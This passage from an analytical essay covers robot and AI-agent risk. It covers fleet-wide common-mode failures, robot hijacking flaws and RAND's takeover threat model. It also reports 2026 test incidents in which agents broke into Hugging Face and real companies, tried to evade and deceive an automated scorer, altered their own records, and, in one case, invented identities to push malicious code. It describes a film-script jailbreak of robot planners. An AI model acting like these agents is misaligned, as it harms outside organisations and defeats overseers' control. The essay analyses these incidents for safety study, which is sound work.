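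The usual answer is that machine learning has overcome such gaps before, given enough data. Brooks replied that speech and image recognition had a head start, because engineers had spent decades learning to record and compress sound and pictures while keeping what people need. Nobody has done the same for touch, so in his view collecting more video only adds to the wrong kind of data.

DeepMind's results are some of the best evidence so far on whether robot hands need humanlike touch, and they are mixed. Its movement model takes images and language as inputs, and its 92% score on unscrewing a bulb is hard to reconcile with the idea that fingers are useless without humanlike touch. But the drop to 36% for screwing one in is roughly what Brooks would predict, since people find the thread by feel. The tests did not vary touch sensing, so they can't settle the question. DeepMind concedes that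 multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging" in a chart caption quoted in eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2*.

Another reply is that robots don't need humanlike hands. The two-fingered grippers' high scores suggest this, but the grippers and the hands did different tasks, so the scores don't establish eesel AI's conclusion that extra joints made the fine work worse. Brooks would accept much of this reply. He predicted that future "humanoids" would have wheels, assorted grippers and unfamiliar sensors, and that people would still call them humanoids. AgiBot's wheeled models suggest that this has already started.

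Jie Tan, a director of robotics at DeepMind quoted by Rachman and colleagues, recently estimated that robots would be part of our daily lives in five to ten years. Three years ago, he added, he would have said it probably wouldn't happen in his lifetime. That is a large change in a short time, though he works for a company that sells the models. I think Brooks's argument counts heavily against robots maintaining factories or replacing all human labour soon, but hardly at all against robots blocking a hospital entrance, which doesn't require fingers.

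### Batteries and repairs

Unlike factory arms, which run on mains power, humanoids carry batteries. Unitree advertises about two hours of battery life for its G1. This limits how long a humanoid can work, and also how long a misbehaving fleet could cause trouble, since robots that can't recharge will stop within hours. The limit is weaker for robots that dock by themselves, as many warehouse machines do, and in 2025 the Chinese maker UBTECH showed a humanoid changing its own battery.

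Robots' dependence on people for repairs is harder to remove. The International Federation of Robotics lists high maintenance costs, missing safety standards and the lack of a strong business case among the reasons so few firms have adopted humanoids. It adds that most current applications are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. Boston Dynamics' Atlas, perhaps the best-known humanoid, is not yet in use at scale, according to an official at its owner, Hyundai, cited by Antena 3.

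The hardware also breaks in public. In October 2026 Unitree unveiled the H2-X, a robot for security and rescue work, with a video of it kicking in a car door and lifting the front of a vehicle. Global Times' *Unitree's newly unveiled humanoid robot stumbles at demo* (2026) reports that it lost part of a leg the next day after a failed side flip. Landymore's *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We’ve Ever Seen* (2026) describes an accident in August, when a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. Neither account gives a cause or suggests that an AI chose to do anything.

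### Faults and decisions

Robots were killing people long before they used foundation models. Larry Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, counted 41 robot-related deaths at American workplaces between 1992 and 2017, most of them involving stationary robots. In a typical accident of this kind, the robot follows its program and moves its arm without detecting that a worker is within reach. In 2023 an industrial robot in South Korea crushed a man who was inspecting it, apparently because its sensors misidentified him as a box of peppers. Unlike the typical accident, this one involved an error in perception, though the robot's job was still very narrow.

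The best-known malfunction of 2026 happened at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August. A humanoid lost its remote-control connection during a demonstration, fell onto its back and began to thrash its arms and legs, according to NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference*. Engineers struggled to power it down, and a columnist in Mint writes that they had to pin it to the floor to do so. The available reports pointed to a technical fault rather than a robot acting independently, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference*, although many people online said that it had gone wild. These accounts rely on videos and second-hand reports, so the failed connection is only the most likely explanation.

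If this explanation is correct, the cause was a control fault and not an AI decision. The incident is still relevant to the threat models because the staff were standing next to the robot and could see that something was wrong, but could not stop it promptly. In the terms used earlier, they had understanding without the means to intervene. A switch on the body that cuts power to the motors, which the Mint columnist asks for, would have stopped the robot whatever the cause.

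Cases where an AI's own decision was the problem are rarer. The clearest is Waymo's recall in December 2025, which followed reports that its cars had driven past stopped school buses. No part had failed, but the driving software had misjudged the situation, and the recall had to cover the whole fleet because every car ran the same software. Barez and his colleagues deliberately produced another case. The robots they tested refused openly malicious orders, such as hitting a person, but stopped refusing when the researchers presented a request as dialogue for a film script. A commercial robot dog then picked out crowds as the best places to put a bomb. The dog carried no explosive and the researchers were in charge throughout, but the test showed a failure of judgement that an attacker could exploit.

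## How could a fleet of ordinary robots do catastrophic harm?

Waymo's school-bus error affected its whole fleet, and an attacker who could change the fleet's software could also affect every vehicle. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) built a threat model around this possibility for the research institute RAND. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, they warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

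The concern here is civilian robots, such as self-driving cars, delivery vehicles, crop-spraying drones and household machines, not robots that a hostile state builds and sends to war. A hijacked robot can be compared to an insider threat, the security term for a spy or saboteur who already works in the building. A robot that cleans an office every night, for example, already has access to it.

Their worst case also involves artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can. As a fault tree, it is roughly:

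catastrophe = many machines AND mobility and dexterity AND onboard computing AND a shared flaw AND an AI able to coordinate the machines AND too few people to respond

Some of these conditions hold today and others are forecasts. The shared flaw is the condition that turns many small risks into a large one.

### Ten thousand robots and one flaw

Suppose a city has 10,000 robots, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing dangerously on any given day. The failures could be independent, like flat tires, or they could be common-mode failures, where all the robots share a flaw and each day there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that something triggers it in all of them.

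| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 10 | 10 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 316 |
| A normal day | Between 4 and 16 failures | No failures |
| A day with 30 or more failures | About once in 11,000 years | About once in three years, and then all 10,000 fail |

The average failure rate can be the same whether ten robots fail each day or 10,000 fail at once, but a repair crew can keep up only with ten a day. The shared flaw also gives no warning, since the robots work perfectly for years before they all fail.

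Robots don't have to share everything for this to matter. If ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two robots, the standard deviation of the daily total is

√(np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

With n = 10,000 and p = 0.001, a correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 32.

Spare robots don't solve the problem either. *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) gives a formula for robots that would repair computers in space, but it applies to any fleet. If A is the chance that enough robots are working, counting only independent faults, and q is the chance of a common-mode failure, which disables many robots at once, then the overall chance that enough are working is about (1 − q)A. With A at 99.95% and q at one in a thousand, the overall chance is 99.85%. Buying more robots can push A towards 100%, but with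 the same q the overall chance can't exceed 99.9%.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves the same point for software agents in finance, showing that adding more agents does not dilute a shock to the model they share. Agents that run entirely different models can still fail together if they react to one another and those reactions are stronger in some conditions than in others. Similarly, robots from five manufacturers might all avoid the same blocked road and jam the same alternative route.

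Robots from different brands may also share flaws. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had people write the same program separately, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents and again found substantial overlap in the failures. Rival robot makers that rely on similar coding agents could therefore sell robots with the same flaw. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a related concern that separately developed AI models may process information in similar ways and so share weaknesses.

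### Fleets that stopped

Common-mode failures have already happened in robot fleets. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of roads in Wuhan, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Police reported no injuries. Baidu had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*, so perhaps a tenth of them failed.

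The police said only that there had been a "system failure". A 2026 commentary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, says the cars lost contact with the company's cloud servers and stopped where they were, as their safety rule required. It also mentions several rear-end collisions. The commentary is a weaker source than the police statement, but if it is right, a precaution that makes sense for one car caused the trouble when a hundred cars took it at once.

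In San Francisco, the shared trigger was a power cut on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire blacked out about a third of the city, including its traffic lights. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm. So many requests came in at once that the answers were late, according to a Waymo statement quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). One stalled car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. The mayor texted the locations of stuck cars to Waymo's chief executive, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

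This is good evidence that too few people may be available to respond. Vermeer and colleagues point out that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who are supposed to protect the public from them. The San Francisco case suggests that a better measure is how many robots need help in the same minute, since Waymo presumably had enough staff for an ordinary Saturday.

Waymo suspended the service that evening but resumed it the next day. It paused its San Francisco service again in November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). In all of these incidents the cars failed by stopping. A stopped car can delay an ambulance, but RAND's worst case requires an attacker to control where the machines go.

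### Strangers at the controls

Sammy Azdoufal, who works in property management, wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum with a games controller, so he wrote an app with help from an AI coding tool. According to *A developer accidentally gained control of more than 10,000 DJI devices* (Sims, 2026), the app gave him access to about 6,700 vacuums in 24 countries. He could drive them around strangers' homes and look through their cameras. DJI fixed the flaw soon after he reported it.

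One person can therefore gain control of thousands of robots, even by accident. But a robot vacuum cleaner can't do much harm, and Vermeer and colleagues observe that a hacked Roomba is far less dangerous than a hacked humanoid.

In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw that gave a nearby attacker complete control of four Unitree models, two humanoids and two robot dogs. The researchers said an infected robot could infect others within wireless range without human help, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). Their published demonstration only restarted a robot, and Unitree said later that month that it had completed most of the fixes. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* points out that how far such an infection would spread depends on how owners configure and update their robots.

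There seems to be no publicly known case of criminals or governments doing anything comparable. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid security from the month before the disclosure, catalogued 39 types of documented attack but found no major public case of a cyberattack on humanoids. According to *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of embodied AI safety, it was still an open research question in October 2026 whether a malicious update or a poisoned map could make a whole fleet behave dangerously in unison.

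RAND's "millions" also needs qualifying, because Vermeer and colleagues added up mobile robots, autonomous vehicles and drones from many manufacturers, which don't all receive updates from the same place. The DJI flaw exposed thousands of robots, and the Unitree flaw affected four models from one maker. To reach millions, an attacker would need to exploit a weakness in a component that many makers use, or break into each maker separately. Connected cars may be the exception, because a single large carmaker can update a great many at once.

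### What the attack still needs

Large numbers of mobile machines exist, though few are humanoids. Mobility is well established for cars and drones, but robot dexterity is much weaker. A robot that struggles to screw in a light bulb would be poorly suited to sabotage that requires careful handling, though it could still ram a fence.

Vermeer and colleagues assume that future robots will have onboard computing, meaning hardware on the robot that could run an AGI. A robot with its own planner could carry on after someone cut its connection, whereas one that takes its plans from a distant server would lose them. Defenders could therefore often stop an attack by today's cloud-connected fleets by disconnecting the robots, provided the attacker hadn't locked them out first.

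The largest assumption in the threat model is that AGI will direct the robots. When Vermeer and colleagues wrote, experts did not agree on when AGI would arrive, and the paper says only that it "might one day" play this role. The model relies on AGI to coordinate the fleet. A human attacker who controls a fleet can send every machine the same order, to stop or to keep driving, but it is far harder to give thousands of machines different tasks in unfamiliar places and change those tasks as the police react. Vermeer and colleagues also expect AGI to help find the flaws. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 suggest that AI can already do some of that work, though they did not have to control physical machines.

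Stalled traffic, blocked emergency routes, spying, and crimes committed with a few hijacked machines all remain plausible if AGI is removed from the paper's model. The coordinated robot insurgency in its worst case is not plausible without AGI, at least on present evidence.

### From stalking to war

Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible harms by who causes them and how serious they are.

| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
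|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile state | Stalking or threatening leaders, officials and their families | A continuing campaign of violence | An insurgency by people, AI and robots | General warfare by people, AI and robots |
| Organised group | Stalking or threatening opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign by people, AI and robots | Several mass-casualty events |
| Individual | Stalking and extortion | Isolated or sporadic assaults | One mass-casualty event | None given |

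The blank in the last row means that they don't expect one person to cause what they call catastrophic damage, even with AGI. Their bar for that is high, since a single mass-casualty attack counts only as "considerable", though it could well be a catastrophe in the sense used here. The rows cover human attackers, but they add in the accompanying text that a misaligned AGI could mount an attack on the scale of a state's. The table gives no probabilities.

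In the main example given by Vermeer and colleagues, hijacked machines attack the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Some start fires and explosions at fuel stores while others keep the emergency services away. About a million people live or work in the area, and the attack would disrupt a third of the country's container shipping capacity. The researchers don't estimate how many of the people within reach of smoke or blast would die.

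The scenario is more plausible than one that requires robots with humanlike hands. But it requires explosives, which no software update can supply. Somebody would have to obtain them, giving the police a chance to notice the plot by ordinary means. This weakens the idea that the robots are one update away from catastrophe, at least in this example.

### Repairs without repair workers

After such an attack, people would have to work out how it happened before they trusted similar robots again. That can take a long time even without an attack. Baidu's service in Wuhan was still suspended a hundred days after the cars stopped, according to the Chinese commentary on the incident.

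Vermeer and colleagues add that trained repair workers might be scarce by then, because robots would have taken over much of their work. Suppose an electricity company has 200 repairers who can each fix five faults a week, and its network normally produces 600 faults a week. The repairers can fix 400 more faults a week than that, so they would take ten weeks to clear 4,000 extra faults caused by an attack. Now suppose robots do most of the repairs and only 50 repairers remain. If the company has to switch off the robots, those 50 people can fix only 250 faults a week, so the backlog would grow by 350 a week even without an attack.

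The same flaw would then cause the damage and disable the robots needed to repair it. This is one of the paper's best arguments, but it concerns a future economy. Robots still do little power line repair, so for now most countries could fall back on human crews.

Vermeer and colleagues still think that the benefits of robots probably outweigh the risks in most contexts, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if people applied them properly. This view is compatible with a risk of catastrophe, because each purchase can be sensible by itself even if the resulting fleet is too dangerous. A hospital that buys a delivery robot gets nearly all of the benefit, while a flaw the robot shares with 10,000 others mostly endangers other people. The paper doesn't give a probability for the worst case, so readers can't tell from it whether any actual fleet is too dangerous.

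### Chinese suppliers

Vermeer and colleagues worry especially about robots made in China. They argue that if Chinese companies became America's main suppliers, the robots might give China a large number of insiders for spying, sabotage and cyberattacks. In 2024 the lobbyist Jacob Helberg made a more lurid version of this argument, warning that Chinese humanoids could strangle people in their sleep. Paul Rosenzweig, a former official at the US Department of Homeland Security, replied that dangerous humanoids were a long way off and a distraction from more important problems with China, according to HotNews.ro's *O posibilă „invazie” pe piața americană a roboților umanoizi din China*.

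On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) barred most new models of foreign-made mobile robots from the US market, citing a finding by security agencies that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer the robots". The rule doesn't affect models the FCC had already approved, robots people already own, or purchases by the federal government. The same month, the House of Representatives passed a defence bill that would stop the Pentagon from buying humanoids made by foreign adversaries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *FCC adds foreign produced robotics power inverters to covered list* (2026).

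According to Liu (2026) in *China's humanoid robots have been taking over the global market*, Chinese companies made 90% of the humanoids shipped in 2025, and the United States was their biggest overseas market. But worldwide shipments that year were only in the thousands, so the danger lies mainly in what Americans might buy later. In *Did the FCC just ban foreign robots?*, the Foundation for American Innovation sees this as a reason to act now, before foreign robots become as embedded as foreign telecoms equipment did.

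The best evidence for the security concern is an older Unitree robot dog, the Go1. It contained a backdoor that connected it to a cloud service in China, and researchers later found it running on networks at MIT, Princeton and other universities, according to Wireless Estimator's *FCC adds foreign-made robots, power inverters to covered list*. Andreas Makris, who discovered the backdoor and helped find the later Unitree flaw, told IEEE Spectrum that he didn't know whether the company was introducing such weaknesses on purpose or through sloppiness. The Go1 shows that a supplier can have a way into its robots, but not that anyone in China has used one for sabotage.

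A manufacturer's nationality is also a poor guide to who can exploit its robots. Azdoufal reached DJI's vacuums from Spain, and anyone close enough could exploit the later Unitree flaw. Waymo is American, and its cars still stalled together. Replacing Chinese robots with American ones would remove one possible attacker's easiest route, but if most buyers chose the same American maker, a single flaw could still affect many robots at once. The ban also has economic aims. Officials want to bring manufacturing back to the United States and expect to exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration bans new Chinese humanoid robots, to protect US AI build-out*, and Beijing calls the policy protectionism. The ban itself is therefore weak evidence for the security concern, although the economic motives don't make that concern false.

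Dependence on one country's robots could also make it harder to tell who was behind an attack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency, which despite its name was about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Participants played senior US security officials, and many thought current capabilities would be insufficient to respond. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. If Chinese-made robots were hijacked, officials would probably suspect China first, whoever had sent the orders.

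## How often do AI systems act beyond their instructions?

The second ingredient, software that makes its own decisions, is dangerous even when nobody has hijacked it, because an AI agent can do harm while carrying out its owner's instructions. In the summer of 2026, two leading AI companies and a British government institute each discovered that agents in their own tests had gone beyond their instructions and acted against real organisations. Just months earlier, in February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* had judged the relevant capabilities too weak to cause a loss of control.

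This behaviour can have three causes. The environment may be misconfigured, so that an agent doing its job reaches something its testers thought they had sealed off. The agent may pursue its task too hard and break rules to get a good score. Or it may have an aim that nobody gave it. It helps to distinguish the last two by checking whether the agent continues after finishing its task, since an overzealous agent has no reason to. The evidence for these causes comes mostly from the reasoning text that models write before they act, so statements below about what an agent "knew" or "wanted" are shorthand for what it wrote.

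### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July OpenAI restarted a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and was instructed to use only that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its public products to measure the models' full abilities. About 95% of the agents later involved in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

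Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and ExploitGym's creators think that 30% to 40% have no legitimate solution. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found agents handing out assignments, vetoing one another's plans and passing on their notes before their time ran out.

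Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit the flags, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and fail any agent that had used a forbidden method. OpenAI was not running that check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had. Instead, they spent the following days trying to get around the check.

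The agents turned to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find clues about the scorer. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet. About 700 agents took part in a break-in the next day. They ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers, copied four private code repositories and took some private data. Many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the others on 13 July.

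Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI discovered its role only because agents had also attacked its internal systems, which set off an alert on 19 July. Its investigators then found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials from its own investigation. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs. On 27 June, for example, an alert led staff to an earlier run of the same test, and they let it continue.

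### What were the agents after?

To find out why the agents joined the attack, METR looked at 100 that joined during the busiest hour. It recorded every motive each agent expressed, so an agent can be counted under more than one motive.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
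| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or earlier records. OpenAI's report describes the agents more simply as looking for the answers online. Since most agents expressed both motives, the two accounts differ mainly in emphasis. The emphasis matters because studying a scorer in order to deceive it is closer to undermining oversight than stealing answers, which is ordinary cheating. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed an interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

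Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". That may be true, but the agents knew the attack was unauthorized. In a sample of transcripts, METR found none that treated it as an intended part of the test. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another called the activity malicious and refused to take part. A third decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen credentials.

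The misconfigured environment clearly contributed, since the impossible tasks gave agents a reason to cheat and the shared store let them communicate. There is also good evidence that they pursued their tasks too hard. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from the 22% that no model had solved. A little arithmetic shows that an unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

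(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

The large effect of task difficulty would be hard to explain if the agents had been pursuing aims unrelated to their tasks. But agents with impossible tasks also worked for longer, which gave them more chances to find the message board and may explain part of the difference.

The best evidence for an aim that nobody assigned is that agents helped one another to their own detriment. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to learn something about the scorer for the others. One reluctant agent wrote, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." These agents often had little to lose, because they were almost out of time or believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. But an agent that cared only about its own score would have had no reason to help.

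OpenAI attributes this cooperation to training, which had rewarded models for working together through an official tool. The models then began cooperating through improvised channels too, and training sometimes rewarded that as well. Training also rewarded other kinds of overstepping. In one exercise, a model had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The model took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

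These findings suggest that the agents had learned habits their developer did not intend, which is misalignment in the sense used here. They do not show that the agents had a long-term plan of their own, since nearly everything they did was aimed at passing a test. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR had argued shortly before the investigation began that independent researchers should examine such questions after an incident, a process that could take weeks or months.

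METR's findings are also less certain than they appear from its numbers. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. One of the investigators, giving a personal opinion on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" and added that it might be the last, though the evidence for that second claim is much weaker.

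### Three companies that Claude broke into

OpenAI's disclosure led its rival Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The six runs affected three organisations. The two that Anthropic managed to reach before publication had not noticed the unauthorised access.

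Anthropic had told these models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment, they did have access, so they didn't need to break out of anything to get online. Their task was to break into a fictional company and find a flag. When the search led to real systems, the models initially took them for part of the exercise.

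They reacted differently as the evidence mounted that the systems were real:

| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Broke into a real company whose web address matched the fictional company's name, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised that the company was real in all four runs, but continued |
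| Claude Mythos 5, in one run | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was simulated |
| An unreleased research model, in one run | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Mythos 5 wrote early on that if the internet were real, publishing the software would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the date on the computers was 2026. It needed an email account to publish the software, and tried to obtain money for a phone number so that it could open one. Anthropic admits that this fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

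Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, and says it saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. But Anthropic was judging its own products, and an independent review by METR was still under discussion when it published. Its conclusion fits the research model best, since that model stopped when it discovered the mistake. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because the misconfiguration explains how that model reached a real company but not why it continued after recognising what it had reached. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which sounds more like an excuse for finishing the task than a sign of a separate aim.

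The research model was the newest of the three, and Anthropic cautiously suggests that more advanced models may behave better. But a few uncontrolled incidents are very little evidence of a trend, as the company acknowledges. Mythos 5, which is also newer than Opus 4.7, later behaved much worse in a different test.

### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models on a hacking challenge, 122 times in total. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions, aimed at real people and organisations, that agents took in 10 of these runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

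In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm but says that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it. The institute learned what was happening on 28 July from a security alert about unusual data transfers, and stopped the tests within an hour.

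Misconfiguration again explains some of this, since in several runs a mistake in the instructions made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope. In other runs, the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. The second group is among the best evidence that an agent can pursue its task too hard even when the task is possible.

Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. According to Out-Law, the institute's technical report lists five factors that may have contributed, including the lack of explicit limits on what the agents could do online. AISI says such instructions had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training. It attributes the deception to the agent's pursuit of its task, not to a hidden aim, though it cannot yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

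Out-Law also mentions commentators who suspected a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were. AI companies do benefit when their products seem powerful, but the suspicion is hard to reconcile with the fact that Hugging Face announced it had been attacked before anyone knew OpenAI's agents were responsible. AISI also does not sell models.

### Why the rates differ so much

Agents overstepped in about 8% of AISI's runs (10 of 122) and in about one in 23,500 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed (6 of 141,006). These rates differ by a factor of roughly 1,900, but they aren't directly comparable because the methods differed. AISI used one difficult challenge with the internet deliberately open, and it counted failed attempts. Anthropic searched a much larger collection of tests and reported only those in which a model had gained access to somebody's real systems.

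Even within AISI's tests, the rate depends heavily on the model. The two actions by GPT-5.6 Sol came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The result for the other five models offers limited reassurance, because even if every run had a 6% chance of an unsanctioned action, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing none in 44 runs. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the internet that later agents found and used.

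OpenAI's agents show why a low overall rate can be misleading. It launched tens of thousands of them, and only about 700 attacked Hugging Face, but most of the others probably never found the message board. The probability that an agent joins can be written as

P(joins) = P(finds the board) × P(joins | finds the board)

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined it. The overall rate was low because few agents had the opportunity to join. In another setting, agents might have such an opportunity much more or much less often.

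None of these figures measures how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because all three organisations had removed safeguards that customers' models normally have and had told the agents to break into something. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But popular products run far more often than tests. If the rate fell from 5% to 0.05%, for example, a million runs would still produce 500 cases. AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

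Agents have also behaved this way on tasks that did not involve hacking. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet to complete, but the agent could not open the online documents it needed. It tried and failed to break through the shared software store to reach the internet. Four days later, an agent that was missing a scientific file left a note in the same store asking others to upload it. Both were training exercises, but the tasks resembled ordinary office and laboratory work.

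### Would a robot do the same?

None of these agents controlled a robot, and no robot accident described so far clearly involved an AI that knowingly exceeded its instructions. Waymo's cars, for instance, misjudged stopped school buses, which is a different kind of error. But like these agents, the planning models in the newest robots break an order into steps, call on other software and try again after a failure. Agents and machines are also becoming more closely linked. Anthropic is previewing a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, and the first users are research laboratories and advanced manufacturers.

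Robots will also often meet impossible tasks, because objects go missing and doors are locked. If the robot with the master key to a block of flats has to deliver a parcel by noon and nobody answers the door, an overzealous planner could let itself in. Whoever gave the robot the key would have misconfigured the environment, and the planner would need no aim beyond completing the delivery.

Mythos 5's mistake about the simulation might be even more serious in a robot, because restoring a backup can't undo a physical injury. Engineers often train and test robots in simulated rooms, where a dropped kettle injures nobody. A planner that mistook a real kitchen for a simulated one could treat a dangerous movement as harmless.

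Physical work slows an agent down. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the weekend attack. A robot making one physical attempt a minute would need almost twelve days to make 17,000, and people would probably notice it long before then. A fleet of 700 robots could make that many in under half an hour, but each would have to be near a useful target.

Tests of how robot-planning models judge danger give some reason for concern, because safeguards trained for chat have failed when the same model directs a robot. The film-script test described earlier is an example, though it measured whether a person could manipulate the model, not whether the model would exceed its instructions on its own.

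Google DeepMind's planner had a 91.3% success rate at a more routine task, recognising when an action should stop or is complete. If its errors were independent, it would get ten such moments in a row right about 40% of the time (0.913¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Many of these errors would be harmless, such as holding a cup for too long, so these figures don't show how often the robot would hurt someone.

Better recognition of danger would help with such errors, but the summer's incidents suggest that it isn't enough. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had broken into a real company and continued, and many of OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was off limits. A planner could also identify every hazard in a set of photographs and still take a forbidden shortcut when its task became difficult. A more informative test would give the planner plenty of time and a parcel it can't deliver without using a forbidden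 key, then count how often it uses the key.

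## Why does human oversight fail?

To stop a planner from using a forbidden key, a supervisor must notice what the planner is about to do, understand why that is wrong and send a command that arrives in time. Even conscientious supervisors fail at this, and the simplest reason is that there may be too few of them.

Suppose R robots each need λ decisions an hour, and a person takes t hours to review one. The number of reviewers who must be at work at any moment is

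N = Rλt

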